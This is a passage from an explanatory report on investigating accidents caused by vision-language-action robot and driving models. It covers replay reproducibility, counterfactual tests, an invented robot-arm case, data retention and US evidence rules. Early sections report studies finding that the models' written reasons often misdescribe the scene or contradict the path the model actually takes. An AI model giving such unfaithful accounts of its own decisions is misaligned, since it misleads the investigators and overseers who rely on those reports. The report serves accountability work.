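Yu and colleagues checked 150 of Alpamayo 1.5's texts by hand. They judged 50 unreliable, mostly because the text described something the images did not support, such as a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Texts about keeping to a lane were usually reliable, but only three of the eight about yielding were. The model's path contradicted 26 of the 100 reliable texts.

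### What the two outputs are good for

A written reason of 100 characters, recorded ten times a second, takes up about 30 kilobytes over 30 seconds, a tiny fraction of the space that activations would need. Attention maps need almost no extra computing. The combined occlusion method takes about five seconds per moment, which is too slow to run while a robot is moving. But π0.5 plans only 2.5 times a second, so an investigator could apply the method to every plan in a 30-second recording in under seven minutes.

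A contradiction between text and path can also be used as a live warning that the path is unsafe. In the sample Yu and colleagues checked, seven of the 26 contradictory paths were unsafe, as were two of the 74 consistent ones. Their best monitor, which gave a language model the path's position within the lane, flagged seven of the nine unsafe paths but also 18 of the 91 safe ones. That is too many false alarms for an automatic emergency stop, but the monitor would be a good way to choose which moments of a long recording to examine first.

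A change in the text may also be informative. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) added noise, fog or bad lighting to 1,996 driving scenes. When Alpamayo-R1's text changed, its path shifted 5.3 times as far as when the text stayed the same. A degraded image can change both the text and the path, so this does not show that the text moved the path. A text of a different length may also use more or fewer random numbers, which alone could change the path even though the researchers reset the random number generator before each run.

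A heat map or a written reason gives an investigator a hypothesis to test. If the map is bright over a parked van, the hypothesis is that the car would have acted differently without the van. Before running the test, the investigator should write down the expected change, such as the car braking half a second earlier. The investigator then removes the van from the recorded images and, separately, removes something of similar size elsewhere in the scene as a control. If both changes have the same effect, the editing itself probably caused it.

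A written reason needs one more step, because the images can affect the path both directly and through the text. When Manalu and colleagues erased an object, the text and the path both changed, so the result could not separate the two routes. An investigator could separate them with four runs of the same moment:

- the original images with the original text;
- the original images with a text that leaves out the pedestrian;
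- images without the pedestrian, with the original text;
- images without the pedestrian, with the text that leaves her out.

If only the edited text changes the path, the sentence was part of the cause. If only the edited images change it, the path responded to the pedestrian directly and the sentence did not influence it. If nothing changes the path, the network was not responding to her at that moment, even though the log contains the word "pedestrian". The investigator would have to repeat all four runs with the same several sets of random numbers. *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) provides a setting that strengthens or weakens the text's influence on the path, so an investigator could also check whether the path shifts gradually as that influence grows.

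## Replaying an incident to test an explanation: a worked example

An investigator who wants to know whether the car would still brake without the pedestrian has to remove the pedestrian from the recorded images and run the network again as it ran before the accident. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes such counterfactual questions as standard in accountability inquiries, and one of its examples is what would have happened if a pedestrian had been visible earlier.

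### What has to survive

The weights alone are not enough for an exact replay. The investigator also needs:

- the software around the network, including its mathematical libraries, and the type of chip it ran on;
- the sensor input as the network received it, because compressed video has slightly different pixels;
- any memory the policy carried from one step to the next, such as earlier images or the rest of a half-finished movement;
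- the random numbers the policy used, or the seed that generated them;
- the timing, meaning when each image reached the network and when the motors acted on the result;
- the calibration, such as the camera's position and the scale that converts outputs into joint angles.

Some inputs are easy to overlook. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the standard template for one language model silently added the current date to every prompt. When a series of tests ran past midnight, the change of date alone caused up to 37.6% of the results to differ. A robot's software might likewise add a date or a battery level to the written instruction, and an investigator who replayed the accident months later would then unknowingly give the network a different input.

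Lost memory is a more serious gap. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) tests a robot policy by restoring one part of its stored memory at a fixed point and measuring whether the robot succeeds at its task. Measuring success matters because a change in memory can alter a movement without making it better suited to the scene.

Investigators can check for such gaps before running a replay. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) does this for software agents by scoring each recorded decision against six preconditions for replay. It runs no replays, and it treats insufficient evidence as a finding.

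### How exactly a network repeats itself

Even with everything on the list, a network may not give the same output twice. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 1,000 and −1,000 and then 0.4, the total is 0.4. If it adds −1,000 and 0.4 first, it gets −999.6, which it rounds to −1,000, and adding 1,000 then gives 0. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most large networks, split long sums into pieces. The order in which they combine the pieces depends on the chip and on how many inputs the GPU processes together (the batch size).

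Cooper's team measured the effect on three language models and four sets of problems. The models always chose the most probable next token (a word or part of one), so there was no deliberate randomness. For 31% to 100% of the problems, the generated text differed between at least two of the three types of Nvidia GPU tested. On a single type of GPU, changing only the batch altered up to 25% of the outputs.

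These figures probably overstate the problem for a single robot decision, because in a long answer one different token early on can change everything after it. The measurements imply that switching chips changes any one choice about 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a text of 1,000 tokens has a 95% chance of diverging somewhere, but a robot movement of seven choices has only a 2% chance. The rate for robots could differ, since a robot policy may have more or fewer near-ties than a language model. Comparable measurements for robot and driving policies are hard to find.

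Saving the random seed does not guarantee an exact replay, because a seed controls deliberate random sampling but has no effect on rounding, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) finds that the output of image generators depends on batch size even with a fixed seed, and many robot policies produce movements in a similar way, by gradually refining random noise. A robot usually processes one moment at a time on its own chip. An investigator who replays 1,000 moments together on a data-centre GPU changes both the batch size and the chip. Nvidia does not promise bit-for-bit identical results across chip designs in its documentation for one of its main neural network libraries, according to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026).

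The simplest precaution is to use the same chip and software as the robot and replay one moment at a time. *EigenAI* (2026) also recommends using a single chip design. *DiFR* (2025) points out that if the model, software and device are fixed, and the software always adds in the same order, a checker can run the network once and look for an exact match. Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in most of the network's calculations. The differences between chips then disappeared in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, and only one problem differed in the twelfth. Fixing the order would make an investigator's replays consistent with one another, but they would match the accident exactly only if the robot had used the same method.

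The investigator should therefore begin with an unchanged replay and compare its output with the robot's recorded movement. If the two differ by more than rounding error, something on the list is missing or wrong, and any later result may apply to a slightly different machine.

### One decision or a whole run

In the simplest kind of replay, the investigator gives the policy the input from one moment and notes which movement it plans. The recording doesn't change in response, so if the car brakes earlier in the replay than it did on the road, the next recorded image still comes from a car travelling at the original speed. A replay of one decision can therefore test an explanation of why the policy acted as it did, but it can't show whether the car would have missed the pedestrian.

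For that, the investigator needs a rollout in a simulator, where each action changes what the policy sees next. Rollouts are harder to interpret. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on software agents, compares decisions at a single point because the later steps of a full re-run may diverge for reasons unrelated to the change under test.

It also helps to repeat the replay. *ReplayRCA* (2026) resets a software agent's surroundings to their exact state before one step, substitutes a different action, and lets the agent continue on its own. It does this several times and reports the share of runs that succeed. *Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) similarly re-runs a recorded episode of a simulated robot moving among pedestrians, replacing one recovery manoeuvre with an instruction to continue. The manoeuvre counts as needed if the robot then fails or arrives clearly later, and as harmful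 if the robot does clearly better.

Both methods work because software can restore the whole scene from a saved state or a seed. An investigator can't restore a street or a factory floor this way, and must instead rebuild the scene from the recording and make assumptions about how people would have reacted.

A newer tool makes it easy to leave out the accident itself. A driving "world model" is a network that takes past video and a chosen path and generates the video the car's camera would record next. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, compare two quantities:

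*p*(*Y* | *H*, *a*′) and *p*(*Y*ₐ′ | *H*, *F*)

*H* is the video up to the moment of choice, *a*′ is the alternative action, *Y* is the resulting video, and *F* is the recording of what really happened next. World models normally calculate the first quantity, a plausible future for a car with that history. An investigator wants the second, the outcome of the alternative action on this occasion. Calculating it means inferring the state of the scene from everything on the recording, changing the action, and predicting forwards from there.

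The researchers tested two world models on 186 simulated cases, such as a car pulling out of a side street. They scored each generated video from 0, if it left the event out, to 1, if it matched the true alternative. The models averaged 0.24 to 0.38 when given only the earlier video, and 0.64 to 0.70 when also given evidence from the recording. An investigator who asked such a model what would have happened if the car had braked could therefore get a convincing video of an empty road. The test covered only one second after the choice, the other vehicles did not react to the car, and the results include no pedestrians. Investigators cannot yet rely on the method to decide whether braking would have saved someone, although Zhang and colleagues name incident analysis and liability assessment as uses for it.

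### An arm strikes a gloved hand

In this invented case, a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model is picking blue cartridges from a tray. A worker wearing a blue glove reaches in to straighten a cartridge, and the arm strikes her hand. Everything on the list has survived except the random numbers.

The worker's expert believes the arm reached for the glove because it was the same colour as the cartridges. The manufacturer's engineer has found an internal signal that a probe reads as "hand present". The engineer thinks this signal was too weak to stop the arm, and proposes retraining the network to strengthen it.

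The investigator writes down what each explanation predicts. If the expert is right, recolouring the glove orange in the images should make strikes much rarer. If the engineer is right, strengthening the signal by adding its direction to the activations should also make strikes much rarer.

The policy planned its next second of movement 0.6 seconds before contact. The investigator reruns that decision 1,000 times with different random numbers and counts a run as a strike if the planned path passes through the space the hand occupied. The investigator then repeats the 1,000 runs with each change.

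| Change | Strikes in 1,000 runs | Reduction, with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 620 (62%) | |
| Glove recoloured orange | 90 (9%) | 53 points ± 3.5 |
| "Hand present" signal strengthened | 600 (60%) | 2 points ± 4.3 |

The margin comes from the usual formula for the difference between two proportions:

1.96 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*)

For the glove, *p*₁ is 0.62, *p*₂ is 0.09 and *n* is 1,000. The square root is 0.0178, which gives a margin of 3.5 points. For the signal, *p*₂ is 0.60 and the margin is 4.3 points.

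The glove's appearance clearly affected the movement. The result also supports a conclusion about this accident, although the original random numbers are lost. Of the 620 sets of random numbers that led to a strike, at most 90 could still lead to one with an orange glove. Recolouring the glove therefore prevents at least 530 of the 620 strikes, or 85%. A civil court that applies a "more likely than not" standard would probably find that persuasive.

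The result is weaker evidence that the policy mistook the glove for a cartridge, because recolouring the glove orange could have reduced the strikes for other reasons. Orange may stand out better against the tray, so that the policy detects the hand sooner. The training recordings may have included people in orange gloves, which would have taught the policy to stop for orange. Or the editing may have left a visible edge that disturbed the network. The investigator can try several other colours, recolour the tray instead, and use the same software to recolour the glove in its original blue. If recolouring it blue also reduced the strikes, the whole result would be suspect.

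To test whether the expert's explanation describes how the policy produced the strikes, the investigator would have to find a signal inside the policy for "cartridge to pick up" and change it. Weakening the signal with the blue glove in view should reduce the strikes, and adding it to the runs with the orange glove should bring them back. If only the colour test succeeds, the investigator knows that the policy responded to the glove's colour but not how the colour led to the strikes.

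### When an intervention does nothing

Strengthening the "hand present" signal had no clear effect. The true effect could be anywhere from an increase of about 2 percentage points in the strike rate to a decrease of about 6. To reduce the margin of error to 1 percentage point, the investigator would need about 18,000 runs with the signal strengthened and 18,000 without.

Using the same 1,000 sets of random numbers in both conditions and comparing the runs in pairs takes less computation. Similar totals can hide many changes in opposite directions. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* raises the same problem about averages. Suppose that strengthening the signal turned 40 strikes into misses and 20 misses into strikes. The reduction would still be 2 points, but the margin of error would be only 1.5 points. The investigator could then conclude that the signal has a small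 effect, and that strengthening it would have prevented about 6% of the strikes (40 of 620).

That still wouldn't prove that the network's failure to register the hand was unimportant. There are several other explanations for a result near zero:

- The change was too weak. The investigator can try larger ones, while checking that the arm still picks up cartridges normally, because a large enough change disrupts any policy.
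- The probe found the wrong signal. It may read information that the network holds but does not use, as the experiments on π0.5 suggested for some instructions.
- The change came too late in the network, as in the first attempts to edit the instruction's activations in π0.5.
- The signal was already at full strength, so the network had registered the hand and moved anyway.

Each possibility implies a different repair, and only the last would give the manufacturer good reason to drop the retraining plan. A positive control would help separate them. If strengthening the signal stops the arm in scenes where it normally stops for a hand, the intervention works and the null result here is more informative. If strengthening the signal has no effect in any scene, the policy probably does not use it.

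The investigator also has to count how many signals were tested. At the 95% confidence level, about one in 20 tests of irrelevant signals will seem to show an effect by chance. An expert who tested 40 signals and reported only the two that seemed to have an effect would have found no more than chance would produce.

The margins cover only variation from the policy's random numbers. A thousand replays of one moment test only one scene, with one tray and one hand position. To recommend a change for every robot of this type, the investigator would need to replay other scenes. Orange gloves would be a poor remedy anyway, because the arm would still strike in 9% of runs. A guard or a separate sensor that stops the arm would protect the worker whichever explanation is right.

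Replay can sometimes help answer the fourth question, where the behaviour came from. *D'BEAST* (2026) studies a small driving agent that stores its estimates of how good each action is in a table. Its method repeats the logged training updates in their original order, leaving out chosen bad experiences, and compares the resulting behaviour. Repeating all the updates reproduces the trained table exactly. The method is limited because an agent without those experiences would have explored differently and had different ones. This matters less for a robot arm trained on a fixed set of human demonstrations, but repeating the training of a network with billions of weights would take far more computation than updating a table.

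### What to store

The arm's network has 32 layers. In each layer it computes 4,096 numbers for each of 300 tokens (image patches and pieces of text). At 2 bytes per number, one step produces 32 × 4,096 × 300 × 2 bytes, or about 79 MB. An uncompressed colour image of 224 by 224 pixels takes 224 × 224 × 3 bytes, or 0.15 MB. The policy runs five times a second.

| | One step | 30 seconds | Eight-hour shift |
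|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 79 MB | 12 GB | 11 TB |
| Images from one camera | 0.15 MB | 23 MB | 22 GB |

The activations take up about 500 times as much space as the images that produced them. A network of this shape also has roughly 7 billion weights, which take up 14 GB, but one copy serves every robot that runs the same version. A manufacturer that released a new version every week for ten years could archive the weights for every version in about 7 TB, which is less space than the activations from one robot's shift take up.

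Manufacturers should therefore keep the inputs and the weights, and investigators should recompute the activations. None of the recording laws covered earlier explicitly requires keeping the weights, although they are cheap to store and nobody can reconstruct them from anything else.

Recomputed activations are evidence about the accident only if the replay is accurate. To help investigators check this, the robot could save a checksum of its activations at each step, a short code that changes if any activation changes. At 32 bytes each, the checksums for 30 seconds would take less than 5 KB. A mismatch would show that the replay was not exact but not how far off it was, so the recorder should also keep the planned movements for comparison. If there is room, it should keep the original camera images too. Shrinking them to 224 by 224 pixels may have blurred the fingers into the tray, and an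 investigator with only the small images could not detect that.

### Who may run the model

A manufacturer has good reason not to hand over its network's weights, since anyone who copies the file has most of the product. US courts can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees them and how. For example, when a case depends on source code, a court may let only named experts read it, on a computer with no internet connection. Weights need a different arrangement, because an expert learns nothing useful from reading billions of numbers and has to be able to run the network.

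The two tests on the arm require different levels of access. To recolour the glove, the expert only has to submit images and receive planned movements, which the manufacturer can allow without revealing the network's weights. To strengthen the signal, the expert has to read and change activations inside the network. A court worried about trade secrets could start with the first kind of access and grant the second only if the behavioural tests leave an important question open.

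The manufacturer could also run the tests itself, as Uber did with its simulation after the Tempe crash, but then outsiders need a way to check the results. The investigator could specify the images, the changes and the random numbers, and compare a checksum of the weights with one taken from the robot after the accident. An independent laboratory could then repeat a random sample of the runs. If the manufacturer had falsified 50 of 1,000 results, repeating 60 of them would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. This works only if replays are exactly reproducible, because otherwise the manufacturer could blame any mismatch on rounding.

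### What a US court would ask

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party calling an expert in US federal court must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added the "more likely than not" standard to the rule's text because many courts had been leaving these questions for the jury to weigh.

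An expert who testified about the arm would therefore have to defend each stage of the replay. The surviving inputs and weights are the facts and data. The controls help show that the expert applied the method reliably. The expert would have to defend the probe separately, because experts must show that any AI tools they rely on are reliable, as the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes in an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

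One way to defend the method is to test it on faults with a known cause. Engineers could train 50 copies of a policy, each with a different planted weakness, and ask the expert to identify the weaknesses without being told what they are. If the expert got 47 right, the success rate would be 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 84% to 98%. Such results would carry more weight in court than a clear but untested explanation.

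The rules are less settled when a party offers AI output without an expert. For example, a technician from the manufacturer might show the jury a printout that reads "hand present: 0.31" but be unable to explain how the probe works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's standards to such evidence. In May 2025, the federal advisory committee on evidence rules voted 8–1 to publish the proposal for comment, and the Justice Department dissented, according to the law firm Proskauer.

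A year later, after mixed comments, the committee revised the draft but did not move it forward. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the new version, which would normally require an expert and would allow other proof of reliability only in exceptional circumstances. Its draft note tells judges to consider, among other things:

- whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case;
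- which records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit the output;
- whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system.

According to the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that the party has not shown that its method is reliable. But the party can overcome this without a mechanistic explanation if an expert describes the training and the party produces validation studies with a low error rate. This concerns AI output that a party offers as evidence, such as the probe's reading, so it would not prevent a claimant from suing over a robot whose policy nobody can explain.

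The rule may never take effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put it more than three years away at the earliest. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration*, a page from a legal advocacy group, says the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether the rule is needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

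Bellin would close the gap differently, by extending the hearsay rule to statements by AI. That rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them. Furman's report describes it as a poor fit for AI because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a machine. Bellin replies that hearsay law already has well-developed ways to separate statements courts should admit from those they should exclude.

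The dispute matters less for accidents like the arm's than for cases where a police officer repeats a chatbot's answer. A party trying to prove why a network moved an arm will almost always need an expert to explain the replay, and Rule 702 already applies to that expert.
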